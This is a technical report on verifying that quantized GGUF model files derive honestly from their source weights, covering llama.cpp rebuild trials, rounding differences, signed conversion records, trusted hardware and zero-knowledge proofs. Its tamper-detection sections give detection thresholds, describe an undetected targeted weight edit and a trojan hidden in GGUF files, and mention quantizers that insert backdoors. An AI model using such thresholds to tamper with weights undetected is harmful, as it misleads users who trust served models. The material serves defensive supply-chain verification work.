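The quantizer in llama.cpp gives the same result every time with the same build on the same machine. Liu and Tsai compiled it in two ways on each of two machines and quantized a model to four formats with each build. They repeated each of these 16 runs ten times, and each run always produced the same bytes. The number of processor threads made no difference. The ambiguity arises only when the builds or machines differ.

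### What publishers disclose

Liu and Tsai examined how many popular GGUF files a stranger could re-derive. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably in Q4_K_M, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB, where GGUF stores the metadata and the list of tensors. A file passed if a stranger could obtain the source weights and any importance matrix, and if the publisher had recorded the quantizer's version and something about the build environment.

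None of the 198 files passed. For 148 of them, the source weights and calibration data were obtainable, and only the record of version and environment was missing. That count is generous because it includes any repository whose declared base model has public weights, and for a fine-tuned model those weights belong to its parent model. Only 111 repositories contained their own full-precision GGUF file.

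The result of zero is partly due to the test's design, because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment and no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai acknowledge this, and also searched the model cards, the web pages where publishers describe their models. On 19 cards the publisher named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers' templates. Sixty cards mentioned hardware such as Apple's processors, but only in connection with running the model. Apart from some partial build flags on one card, they found nothing about how anyone had compiled the quantizer.

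The census also doesn't show that the files are impossible to reproduce. Of the 198 files, 154 use formats with a scale search like Q4_K's, in which an unrecorded environment can change the output. For the other 44, including 23 in Q8_0 or Q4_0, nobody has established that the missing record matters. A verifier who guesses the environment and gets a matching hash doesn't need a record, because the match is convincing however the verifier arrived at it. Liu and Tsai's own rebuilding trial implies that at least 3 of the 198 files would pass this way. The true number could be much higher, but finding it would require trying to rebuild them all.

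### Rebuilding published files

For the trial, Liu and Tsai chose four of bartowski's repositories from the census. Bartowski discloses more than most publishers, and each repository offers a full-precision GGUF file, an importance matrix and the name of the llama.cpp release. They rebuilt a Q4_K_M and a Q8_0 file from each repository and compared them with the published ones tensor by tensor. They did this on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and on arm64, the family that includes Apple's recent processors.

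The first rebuilds used only what the model card provides: the release, the published importance matrix and the standard preset. Later rebuilds also used the recipe, copied from the served file's list of tensors. On arm64, Liu and Tsai also tried a compiler setting that stops the processor from fusing multiplications with additions. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly.

| Published file | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe | arm64, with recipe, fusing off |
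|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

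With the card's information alone, the Q8_0 version of Qwen2.5-7B was the only one of the eight files that matched, and none of the Q4_K_M files did. With the recipe and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight matched on x86 and five on arm64.

The publisher's undisclosed departures from the standard preset account for the improvement on x86. Liu and Tsai also rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B on x86. Using the recipe instead of the standard preset for each format's name raised the number of matches from zero to 23. For IBM's granite-4.2-3b, which the same publisher quantized with a newer release, the recipe raised the number of matching tensors in the Q4_K_M file from 263 of 363 to all 363.

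Labels are a problem outside GGUF too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that the label "INT4" is not enough to identify a quantized model. The details it lists as necessary for reproduction include the group size, the calibration data, the layers the converter left unchanged, and the software and hardware.

No rebuild matched the published Q4_K_M file for Qwen2.5-7B. The publisher made it with llama.cpp release b3772, which by default compiles the quantizer for the exact processor of the build machine. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and setting, and the best reproduced 170 of the 339 tensors. In their earlier pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B, also quantized with b3772, four honest rebuilds gave three different files, none of them equal to the published one. The mismatches are not evidence of tampering. The publisher probably used a machine or compiler that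 Liu and Tsai didn't try, but the verifier can't confirm this.

The step before quantization, conversion to 16 bits, was tested in only one repository. Converting the developer's checkpoint of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the converter version named on the card reproduced the published 16-bit file exactly, twice, on a different machine from the publisher's. A newer converter produced the same tensors but different metadata. An exact match is plausible for a cast because it rounds each weight separately and has no sums whose order could change. For this repository at least, a verifier can tie the 16-bit file to the developer's own release.

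All of these files come from one publisher, and all but the Granite files belong to the Qwen family. Other publishers' files may be harder to check. Unsloth, which counted over 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days, selects layers by its own method and uses its own calibration text. It offers its importance matrix for download, but a verifier rebuilding such files would also need any changes the publisher had made to the quantizer. Liu and Tsai noticed several model cards that advertise a custom quantizer.

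The trial also left out the metadata, because llama.cpp's quantizer writes the importance matrix's file path into the file, and this path differs between machines. A verifier should replace the path with a fixed value and then compare the whole file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attackers had hidden a Windows trojan after the last tensor of GGUF files, so every tensor in such a file could still match an honest rebuild.

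### How one rounding step changes the codes

The compiler setting in the trial concerns fused multiply-add, a single instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. It is faster than separate operations and usually slightly more accurate. Engineers call it contraction when a compiler replaces the two operations with this instruction.

The opportunity comes up throughout the scale search, because the error of each trial scale is a running total of squared errors, each multiplied by its importance.

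Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and the best total so far is 12.2. For the next trial scale, the running total has reached 6.54, and the last weight adds its importance, 1.23, multiplied by its squared error, 4.56. The exact product is 5.6088.

- With separate operations, the product rounds to 5.61. The sum is 12.15, which rounds to 12.2. This isn't lower than the best total, so the quantizer keeps the old scale.
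- With the fused operation, the sum is 12.1488, which rounds to 12.1. This is lower, so the quantizer switches to the new scale.

Real 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so such near-ties are rare. But a model with 7 billion weights has over 200 million sub-blocks, each with about 20 trial scales, so some near-ties will occur.

When the scale changes, the stored codes can change too. For the eight weights in the earlier Q4_K example, the trials with 15 and 14.8 steps produce the same codes except for the weight 0.4375, which gets 11 with 15 steps and 10 with 14.8. The best-fitting scales are about 0.0974 and 0.0995, respectively. The search selects the 15-step trial over the other because its error is much smaller. In a sub-block where two neighbouring trials nearly tie, however, a fused operation can change which one the search selects, moving one code by a whole step and slightly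 shifting the other restored weights through the new scale.

Liu and Tsai measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using release b10448 on an Apple M4 machine and an x86 Linux machine. The default builds produced different files in Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS, which all use a scale search, but identical files in Q8_0, which does not. The restored value differed for 0.22% of the weights in Q4_K_M and 0.056% in Q5_K_M. The stored scales had the highest rate of differing bytes, about 1 in 800. The codes had a lower rate but take up much more of the file, so they accounted for 73% of the differing bytes.

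The two machines disagreed because of their compilers' defaults. All arm64 processors have the fused instruction, and clang uses it by default. The basic x86 instruction set doesn't include it, so a quantizer compiled to run on any x86 processor has to round twice. Newer x86 processors have it, which helps explain why release b3772, compiled for the exact processor at hand, has more possible outputs. The C language hardly restricts any of this. A contributor to *[FP] Constant folding of floating-point operations*, a thread on the LLVM compiler project's forum, points out that with contraction allowed, the result of an operation can depend on the code around it.

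### The compiler setting and its cost

The option -ffp-contract=off tells the compiler to round after every operation. When Liu and Tsai compiled the quantizer with it on both machines, the two machines produced identical files in all four formats. Q4_K_M files made with the older release b3772 also matched, with and without an importance matrix.

The setting has almost no effect on quality. On a standard text from Wikipedia, the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 10.750 with fusing off and 10.744 with the default arm64 build. The difference is 0.06%, with a standard error almost as large, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Liu and Tsai tested only this model and format, but there is no obvious reason to expect a loss elsewhere. Neither way of rounding is the correct one, and the two files differ only where the quantizer found two scales almost equally good.

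In the trial at release b9222, the Q8_0 files for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B each had one tensor that still differed between arm64 and x86 with fusing off. This tensor contains blocks in which every weight is zero, so the block scale is zero too. Dividing a weight by the scale is then zero divided by zero, and the two processors turn the result into different codes. The server multiplies the codes by zero, so the model behaves identically, but the hashes don't match. The quantizer could avoid this by always writing the same code in an all-zero block. Until it does, the converter has to record the processor type.

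A developer who goes by theadamdanielsson on GitHub reported the contraction problem before Liu and Tsai did, and proposed the fix to llama.cpp in July 2026 as pull request 25353, which turns off fusing for the file that contains the quantization code. The pull request was still open in September 2026, the latest status that Liu and Tsai give. The project has since released version 1.0.0, which Bevenius (2026) announced on November 13 in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*. A verifier should therefore check the compiler settings of the particular release rather than assume that fusing is on or off.

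The same developer maintains ggufpacker, which makes re-derivation practical for publishers, who usually offer a model in a range of sizes. It stores the exact inputs a user needs to regenerate each file, and public test machines confirm that different computers produce the same bytes. The project publishes these confirmations for files whose quantizer included the fix. For older files, it reports that Q8_0 versions regenerate exactly, but most K-format versions need a stored correction to the regenerated file, and it can't certify those.

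Even with fusing off, the converter has to record the release and the compiler setting, because a new release can change the search itself. No one has shown that the output is the same on every machine, either. Liu and Tsai tested two combinations of processor and compiler, and the newest release in their trial was b10603. By November 24, The Stack Sentinel's *llama.cpp performance by build* (2026) was testing b12648. Someone would have to repeat the comparison for each release that publishers use, which could be done with automated tests. IBM, for example, already converts and tests its Granite models in an automated pipeline with public code, and could presumably add a second processor type.

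### Recomputing the importance matrix

All the rebuilds in the trial used the importance matrix the publisher provided. Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute the matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B. They had the 16-bit model, the stated release, and the publisher's calibration text, whose hash they confirmed.

Liu and Tsai's new matrix had the same 186 entries as the publisher's and the same token count in each, but none of the entries had identical values. The typical difference was about 5.5 parts in 100,000. Their arm64 and x86 machines also disagreed, by about 2.2 parts in 100,000. Turning off fusing on arm64 changed nothing, so the likely cause is the order in which different processors add up the squared activations. Since neither machine reproduced the publisher's values, Liu and Tsai suspect that the publisher's run added up the values in yet another way. The publisher may have used a graphics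 processor.

They then quantized the model again with the recomputed matrix, using the same recipe and build that had reproduced the published Q4_K_M file exactly, and 141 of the 335 tensors changed. So the publisher has to supply the original matrix, with a hash that ties it to the served file. A verifier with the same calibration text can still check that a recomputed matrix agrees with the publisher's to within a few parts in 10,000. This check should catch a matrix computed from a completely different text, but not one that somebody has adjusted slightly.

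The same difficulty may affect other quantization methods. GPTQ and AWQ also depend on activation statistics and usually run on GPUs, and in GPTQ an early difference can spread along a row. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's quantizer, which runs on the CPU. They expect the other methods may need trusted hardware instead.

### When honest rebuilds disagree

Verifiers often can't recreate the build of a file that already exists. They can only compare the served file with a rebuild that would differ from it even if the conversion was honest, and judge whether the differences look innocent.

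Liu and Tsai tested whether this is feasible by comparing honest rebuilds with files in which they had moved randomly chosen codes up or down by one. They measured each change as a fraction of the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. Between the two arm64 builds in Q4_K_M, the typical honest change was 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a code by one typically changed the weight by 0.27, about 20 times as much. Honest differences mostly come from small shifts in a scale, but an altered code can't move by less than one step.

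The verifier can therefore count the weights that changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raise an alarm if there are too many. Liu and Tsai define the detection floor as the smallest share of altered weights that this test reliably detects. For Q4_K with the two arm64 builds, the floor was 0.02% of a tensor's weights.

The floor rises when the verifier doesn't know which build the converter used. Between the two arm64 builds, 0.018% of the weights exceeded the limit of 0.1 without any tampering. With an importance matrix the share was 0.034%, and between a build for one specific x86 processor and the reference it was between 0.13% and 0.19%. If 0.1% of the weights in a served file exceed the limit, the verifier has good reason for suspicion only if they know that the converter used an arm64 machine. A verifier who has to allow for the x86 build must set the alarm threshold at 0.19%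 to avoid accusing honest converters, and the test then detects altered files only from about 0.2% upwards. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.1 billion Q4_K weights, an attacker could alter about two million of them without raising the alarm. Any further environment that the verifier has to allow for can raise the alarm threshold again.

A test that counts changes would miss a few large ones, so Liu and Tsai also measured the largest single change in each file. The largest in any honest file was 2.36 standard deviations, while moving one weight to its most distant code produced a change of at least 2.40. That margin is thin and based on only six pairs of honest builds from one model family, so another pair could easily eliminate it.

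They also multiplied all the superblock scales by a constant. No test detected a 0.5% increase, which raised perplexity by a hardly noticeable 0.29%. The test did detect a 2% increase, which ruined the model.

An attacker who chooses the edits carefully can be much harder to detect. The small edit that led Qwen2.5-1.5B to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" passed all of these tests. The tests measure how many weights changed and how far, which is a poor guide to the effect on the model's answers. Such a comparison can expose a bug or careless tampering, but it can't prove that a file hasn't been tampered with. For that, Liu and Tsai rely on exact re-derivation, in which any edit, targeted or not, changes the hash.

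### Checking a random sample of blocks

A verifier who can reproduce the conversion exactly could save work by recomputing only some of the blocks. The converter would commit to the served file with a Merkle tree, and the verifier would then request blocks at random.

Suppose that the file has N blocks, that an attacker has altered m of them, and that the verifier checks k. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The verifier misses the tampering only if all k blocks come from the N − m unaltered ones. There are C(N − m, k) such choices out of C(N, k), so the probability of catching the attacker is

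P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

With 10 blocks, 2 of them altered and 3 checked, the verifier misses in 56 cases out of 120, so P is about 53%.

For a large file, an approximation is easier to use. The probability of a miss is the product of k factors,

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …

one for each block checked. None of them is larger than 1 − m/N, so the product is at most (1 − m/N)^k, which is at most e^(−km/N). For a 95% chance of detection, this has to be no more than 0.05. That holds when km/N is at least ln 20, or about 3, so k has to be about 3N/m.

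Liu and Tsai work this out for a model with 7 billion weights, where N is about 27 million, and an attacker who altered 100 blocks. The verifier has to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file. At 800 bytes per Merkle proof, the proofs alone take up about 650 MB, although combining proofs that share parts of the tree can make this several times smaller. The verifier also needs the source weights for each block. If the developer published only a single hash of the whole source file, the verifier has to download all 14 GB to authenticate any part of it, and then has everything needed to redo the whole conversion.

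Sampling also saves work only in formats with independent blocks, such as Q4_K with a fixed importance matrix. For GPTQ, a verifier would have to requantize the row up to the chosen block.

The number of blocks to check depends heavily on how many are wrong. If a bug damaged 10,000 blocks, about 8,100 checks are enough. If an attacker altered only one block, P is k/N, and the verifier has to recompute 95% of the file for a 95% chance of finding it. The "hot" edit was close to this extreme, because the embedding row it changed has only 1,536 weights, or six superblocks out of about six million. A verifier would have to recompute about 39% of the model for a 95% chance of finding one of them, so it makes more sense to recompute the whole model.

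## Signed conversion records and trusted hardware

In the rebuilding trial, Liu and Tsai had to work out the publisher's recipe and compiler settings, which the publisher could have recorded. They propose that converters sign a record of everything that went into a conversion, so that someone else can repeat it and know what a mismatch means.

### The contents of a record

The record has to identify the source weights, the importance matrix, the non-weight parts and the served file by hash, and state the recipe and the build environment in full. The example below is for the Q4_K_M file of IBM's granite-4.2-3b that Liu and Tsai reproduced exactly on an x86 machine. The model, quantizer release, number of tensors and processor family are real, but the hashes, compiler version, individual recipe entries and details of the cast are made up for illustration.

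| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer's checkpoint | ibm-granite/granite-4.2-3b, list of file hashes with root 7c1e…08 |
| Cast to 16 bits | llama.cpp b10603, Transformers 5.8.0 |
| Source weights | 16-bit GGUF file, SHA-256 3f9a…c2 |
| Recipe | Formats of all 363 tensors: attention queries in layer 0, Q5_K; attention values in layer 0, Q6_K; and so on |
| Importance matrix | SHA-256 b04d…71, with a download address |
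| Calibration text | SHA-256 e8a2…5f |
| Non-weight parts | SHA-256 15c7…9a of the metadata, with the matrix's file path replaced by "imatrix" |
| Quantizer | llama.cpp b10603 |
| Build | gcc 14.2, basic x86-64 instructions, -ffp-contract=off |
| Served file | SHA-256 91bd…e4 |
| Signature | Converter's signature over all the fields above |

The record needs download addresses as well as hashes, because an auditor can't recover a file from its hash. The address matters most for the importance matrix, because Liu and Tsai could not recompute one exactly. The hash of the calibration text lets an auditor check roughly where the matrix came from, though it isn't needed to repeat the quantization. For older releases such as b3772, the build entry would also have to list the processor's instruction set.

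IBM comes closer to such a record than most publishers. It publishes a table for its own GGUF conversions that gives the Transformers version and llama.cpp release for each recent language model, such as 5.8.0 and b9850 for granite-4.2-3b. But these are versions known to work, and the table lists two of each for granite-guardian-3.3-8b, so someone rebuilding the published file can't tell which pair produced it.

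### What existing standards require

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes three main kinds of claim that a signature can support. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain hash, a provenance claim states that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and a property claim states something else about it, such as its benchmark score. The coalition wants producers to sign every quantized model separately from its parent. But signing the quantized file alone makes only an integrity claim. A producer can make a provenance claim by also signing a record of the conversion.

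OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, protects the integrity of a model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature file as a signed list of all the files in a model and their hashes, with an optional section for annotations. In *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later release of the signing software, the signed statement is still a list of file paths and hashes. If a repository includes an importance matrix, the signature covers it, but nothing links the matrix to the file made with it.

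IBM signs Granite models with this software. IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users to confirm the signer's identity and check that no files have been added, removed or modified. This check is useful to whoever converts the model, but it can't succeed on a quantized version.

SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, covers provenance. Its records use the in-toto format, in which a signed statement identifies one or more files by hash and makes a claim about them. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) shows how version 1.2 of the SLSA format describes a software build, with separate entries for what someone requested and what the build used. If someone requests a project's main branch, for example, the record contains both that request and the specific commit used. Quantization needs the same distinction, since "Q4_K_M" is a request and the list of 363 tensor formats is the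 result.

A conversion record would fit into this format without new syntax. The source weights and the importance matrix could go in the list of dependencies, and the compiler settings among the build parameters. But nothing requires a converter to fill in these entries. Liu and Tsai conclude that SLSA needs a quantization profile that makes them mandatory and defines their contents.

CycloneDX ML-BOM is an inventory format for the components and datasets of a machine-learning system. An inventory can list a model and its parent, but Liu and Tsai found no requirement that it include the importance matrix used for quantization or the environment in which the conversion ran.

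Only one of the schemes has a record made specifically for quantization. Sharif (2026) proposes it in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body that has not adopted it. In version 00, from March 2026, the record contains hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantizer program, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. It identifies the recipe only by a label, "gguf-q4_k_m" in the draft's example, and has no field for the importance matrix. The program's hash identifies the quantizer but, as Liu and Tsai point out, doesn't help someone on another processor build an equivalent one. They found the same gaps in version 01, from August 2026.

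Sharif recommends that verifiers reject files with unusually large rounding errors. Liu and Tsai's "hot" edit would probably pass such a check because its changes were so small. Version 00 also describes nine steps for verifying the whole chain from a model's output back to its training data, but none of them checks the quantization record.

| Field | OpenSSF Model Signing | SLSA 1.2 with in-toto | CycloneDX ML-BOM | IETF draft |
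|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Only if in the signed folder | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Importance matrix | Only if in the signed folder, with no link to the output | Possible | Not required | No |
| Non-weight parts | Within the file hashes | Within the output's hash | Possible | Within the output's hash |
| Served file | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Format of each tensor | No | Possible | Not required | Preset name only |
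| Quantizer release | No | Possible | Not required | Name and program hash |
| Processor, compiler and flags | No | Possible | Not required | Only through the program hash |

### Rebuilders and a public log

Even a complete record is an unverified claim by the converter until somebody repeats the conversion. Most users won't do this, so Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders do it for them. Each rebuilder downloads the inputs, runs the conversion, compares the hashes, and publishes a signed statement of whether the file matched. These statements go into an append-only log that anyone can read. A user hashes the served file, looks up the results for that hash, and checks a few signatures.

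The log has to be append-only so that nobody can remove a report of a mismatch without being detected. Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publish its root. The operator can prove that each new root covers all the entries under the old one, but not if any of those entries have been deleted. Readers also need to compare the roots they have seen, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs such a log for software signatures.

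A dishonest rebuilder could report a mismatch that didn't happen, but anyone who doubts the report can run the conversion again. A false report of a match is more dangerous when nobody else has checked the file. Users should therefore look for matches from rebuilders they have some reason to trust, and treat a file without any results as unchecked. Rebuilders may never check less popular files.

The user also has to check where the source weights came from. A converter could alter the 16-bit file, quantize the altered file correctly, and sign an accurate record of that step. Every rebuilder would then report a match. To rule this out, somebody has to repeat the cast that produced the 16-bit file and compare the checkpoint's hashes with the ones the developer signed.

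Organizations can automate these checks. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before it enters a company's systems. The gate verifies signatures and in-toto statements, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists what is missing.

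Tan and colleagues' gate could also require a conversion record and a matching rebuild, but their proposal doesn't include this. Its claims about training include the software environment and code history, while its claims about a released file cover the file's identity, format, scan results and required permissions. The four-page position paper doesn't report any measurements of the gate's overhead, but Tan and colleagues plan to measure how long it takes per file and how often it quarantines harmless files.

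### Running the conversion on trusted hardware

Rebuilders can't check a conversion if the developer keeps the source weights secret. They can also establish little if honest runs give different outputs, as may happen with GPTQ and AWQ on graphics processors. In both cases, the converter can run the conversion on trusted hardware, which signs a statement about what it ran. The alternative for secret weights is a cryptographic proof, which takes far more computation.

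The hardware in question is a processor with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts. Recent server processors from AMD and Intel can protect a whole virtual machine in this way, so the owner of the server can start and stop the machine but can't read its memory through software. Arko and Asad's Kettle uses such machines to build software. A model conversion could follow the same steps:

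1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each component it loads: the firmware, the operating system's kernel and its startup options, the rest of the system, and the program that supervises the conversion. It combines the hashes into one measurement by the rule new measurement = H(old measurement, component hash). Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the result.
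2. The supervising program hashes the source weights, importance matrix, recipe and quantizer, runs the quantizer, and hashes the served file. It writes all of these hashes into a record.
3. The program passes the record's hash to the processor, together with a random number from whoever requested the conversion, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the record's hash and the random number with a key that no software on the server can read.

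The verifier checks the resulting attestation report by confirming that the signature traces back to AMD or Intel, that the measurement belongs to an approved system, and that the hashes of the record and the served file match. This takes one signature check and a few comparisons, and the verifier doesn't have to repeat the conversion. Kettle writes its records in the SLSA format, so the processor could sign much the same record that rebuilders would use.

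The verifier still has to know which measurement to expect. Lilly (2026), in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, argues that a measurement is meaningful only if outsiders can rebuild the system from source and get the same hash. Kettle's system image is reproducible for this reason. Trusted hardware therefore limits the need for reproducible builds to the conversion system, which is the same for every model.

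The best available overhead figures come from software builds. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) reports 42 seconds of extra start-up time and a 14% increase in build time. Its system could build complex projects such as the Clang compiler without changes to the source code or build scripts. With the same overhead, a ten-minute quantization would take about twelve minutes. It could take longer, because the protected machine would have to load and hash many gigabytes of weights.

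Their design also runs the build in a sandbox inside the protected machine, separate from the supervising program. A sandbox would be useful for models too, because some checkpoint formats can run code when a program opens them, and without a sandbox that code could interfere with the program that writes the record. Kettle doesn't have a sandbox yet, but Arko and Asad plan to add one.

### Secret weights and graphics processors

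*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design for software that also suits secret source weights. A protected machine receives private source code and a private build configuration. It publishes their hashes, the measurement of the resulting program, and an attestation report that connects them. The program goes only to the servers that will run it. If source weights take the place of source code, the verifier learns that weights with one hash became a served file with another, without seeing either file.

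The first hash is useful only if the verifier can connect it to something, such as a commitment the developer made after training. If a proof of training used a different kind of commitment, the program in the protected machine would have to compute that one too. The hash of the recipe hides very little, because anyone can hash the common recipes and see which one matches.

Kettle has an optional procedure for developers who don't want the server's owner to see the weights. The protected machine creates an encryption key and obtains an attestation report that covers the key. The developer checks the report before sending any data, and encrypts the data so that only that machine can read it.

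Conversions on graphics processors are harder to cover because Kettle and the prototype by Hugenroth and colleagues protect only work done on the main processor. *Atlas* (2025), a framework that tracks machine-learning pipelines with trusted hardware, leaves specialized accelerators and training across several machines to future work. Graphics processors with such protection are becoming available. Sharif's draft, for example, has a field for an attestation from an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, but uses it for the deployed model, not the quantization.

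Trusted hardware could already help with the importance matrix, which llama.cpp can compute on an ordinary processor. The protected machine would attest that a given model and text produced the matrix. Rebuilders could then repeat the quantization with that matrix, and only the matrix would depend on trust in the hardware.

### What the verifier has to trust

A verifier who accepts an attestation trusts the processor's manufacturer, its signing keys and its firmware. Arko and Asad expect researchers to keep finding vulnerabilities in that firmware. They also exclude physical attacks, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory. Excluding them is a serious limitation for model conversions, because the converter may own the server. The attestation would be more convincing if the conversion ran at a cloud provider with no interest in the outcome.

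The measurement also describes the system's state at startup. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who corrupts a program's memory later can go unnoticed. A malformed checkpoint that exploited a bug in the conversion program could therefore change the output without changing the measurement.

Even if the hardware works, an attestation shows only that an approved program ran on the committed inputs, not that the program is correct. If a llama.cpp release had a bug that damaged certain tensors, the processor would still sign the record of the damaged file, and rebuilders using the same release would reproduce the damage. A dishonest converter could also write a quantizer that inserts a backdoor, run it on genuine hardware, and receive a genuine signature. The verifier could detect this only by comparing the quantizer's hash with that of a version whose source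 code somebody has examined.

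## Proving the conversion without revealing the weights

A developer who wants to keep the source weights secret without relying on trusted hardware needs a cryptographic proof of the conversion. The developer publishes one commitment to the source weights W and another to the served file Q, and proves in zero knowledge that the committed data satisfy

Q = T(W, θ, C, M)

The build environment E is left out because T must now be a public procedure with exactly one correct output, whatever machine runs it. The recipe θ is also public, and the calibration input C is either public or has its own commitment.

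If the developer releases the served file but keeps the source weights secret, the verifier can read the codes and scales, and the proof reveals nothing about W beyond what the codes and scales already reveal. A company that serves a model only through an API would keep both the file and the source weights secret. Its proofs of inference then have to use the same commitment to Q as the proof of conversion, or the verifier can't tell whether the model that ran is the one that was converted.

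### Existing provers start after the conversion

No published system appears to prove this statement for post-training quantization or pruning. Existing provers start from an already converted model.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical order of events. Each participant trains a model on private data, quantizes it to integers, and commits to them. The organizer releases the test data only after the commitment, so nobody can tailor a model to the test. The participant then proves the accuracy of the committed integers. This is enough for the paper's purpose, because the accuracy claim is about the quantized model. But the proof would be just as valid if the participant had quantized a different model from the one they trained.

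*TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) is the closest work on pruning. It prunes image classifiers and leaves the zero weights out of the circuit, the set of equations that the proof checks. It also rescales the neurons so that the lookup tables can be smaller. Together, these changes cut proving time and memory, one by 46% and the other by 67%, but the paper's abstract and introduction differ on which is which. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The pruning happens before the proof begins, so the proof doesn't show a verifier whether the right weights were removed.

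Other systems also leave the conversion unproven. *Towards Quantization-Native Zero-Knowledge Verification for INT4 Large Language Model Inference* (Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues) takes the output of GPTQ or AWQ as given and uses a 16-entry table to prove that every weight is a valid 4-bit code. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) commits to weights in the formats that servers use, including BF16 and 8-bit and 4-bit floating point. A server that runs the BF16 checkpoint itself has no conversion to prove, but an 8-bit or 4-bit model was converted before the commitment. *Bionetta* (2025) writes the trained weights into the circuit as constants, so proving multiplication by them takes almost no work. Its weights have to be public, so anyone who has the source weights can repeat the conversion.

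Two papers relate one set of weights to another, but both address fine-tuning rather than rounding. *ZKPROV* (2025) includes a layer-by-layer proof that adding committed differences to a base model's weights gives the fine-tuned model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes certificates for the norm, rank and sparsity of the change that fine-tuning makes.

The construction below therefore combines known parts, mostly from provers for training and inference, and nobody seems to have built all of it.

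### Proving one rounded weight

The central step is rounding a quotient to the nearest integer. For positive integers a and c, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the equation

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 2c − 1

They needed it because rounding down made their training less accurate. Dividing both sides by 2c shows that b is a/c + ½ rounded down, which is a/c rounded to the nearest integer.

If a = 26 and c = 8, the quotient is 3.25. The left side is 60, and 60 = 16 × 3 + 12, so b = 3 and r = 12. A prover who claims b = 2 would need r = 28, and one who claims b = 4 would need r = −4. The remainder must be between 0 and 15, so a range check rejects both.

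The range check must be exact, or a tie can round either way. With a = 28, for example, the quotient is 3.5 and the left side is 64, which equals both 16 × 4 + 0 and 16 × 3 + 16. The condition r ≤ 15 excludes the second answer. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state this condition correctly, but the range check they print only requires 2c − r to be at least zero, which also allows r = 16. An occasional tie that rounds the other way hardly matters in training, but in a conversion this check would let a dishonest prover choose between two codes at every tie. Ties are common because BF16 has so few distinct values, and a model with 7 billion weights probably has millions of ties. Requiring 2c − 1 − r to be at least zero excludes r = 16.

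### Signs and tie rules

The equation also works for negative weights. For a = −26, the left side is −44 = 16 × (−3) + 4, so b = −3. A finite field has no negative numbers, so the prover adds an offset before the range check. Solberg, for example, checks that an 8-bit code plus 127 lies between 0 and 254.

As written, the equation rounds ties up, so 3.5 becomes 4 and −3.5 becomes −3. GGUF's Q8_0 format rounds ties away from zero. To prove this rounding, the prover commits to the weight's sign and magnitude separately, rounds the magnitude, and restores the sign.

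The K formats round ties to the even number, which takes a little more work. A tie occurs exactly when r = 0. The prover supplies a flag t and a helper value u such that

t·r = 0 and t + r·u = 1

The second equation forces t to be 1 when r is zero, and the first forces t to be 0 otherwise. The prover also splits b into 2h + p, where p is 0 or 1, and the final code is b − t·p. For example, with a = 20 and c = 8, the quotient is 2.5 and the rounding equation gives b = 3 with r = 0. Then t = 1 and p = 1, so the final code is 2.

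### The block's largest weight

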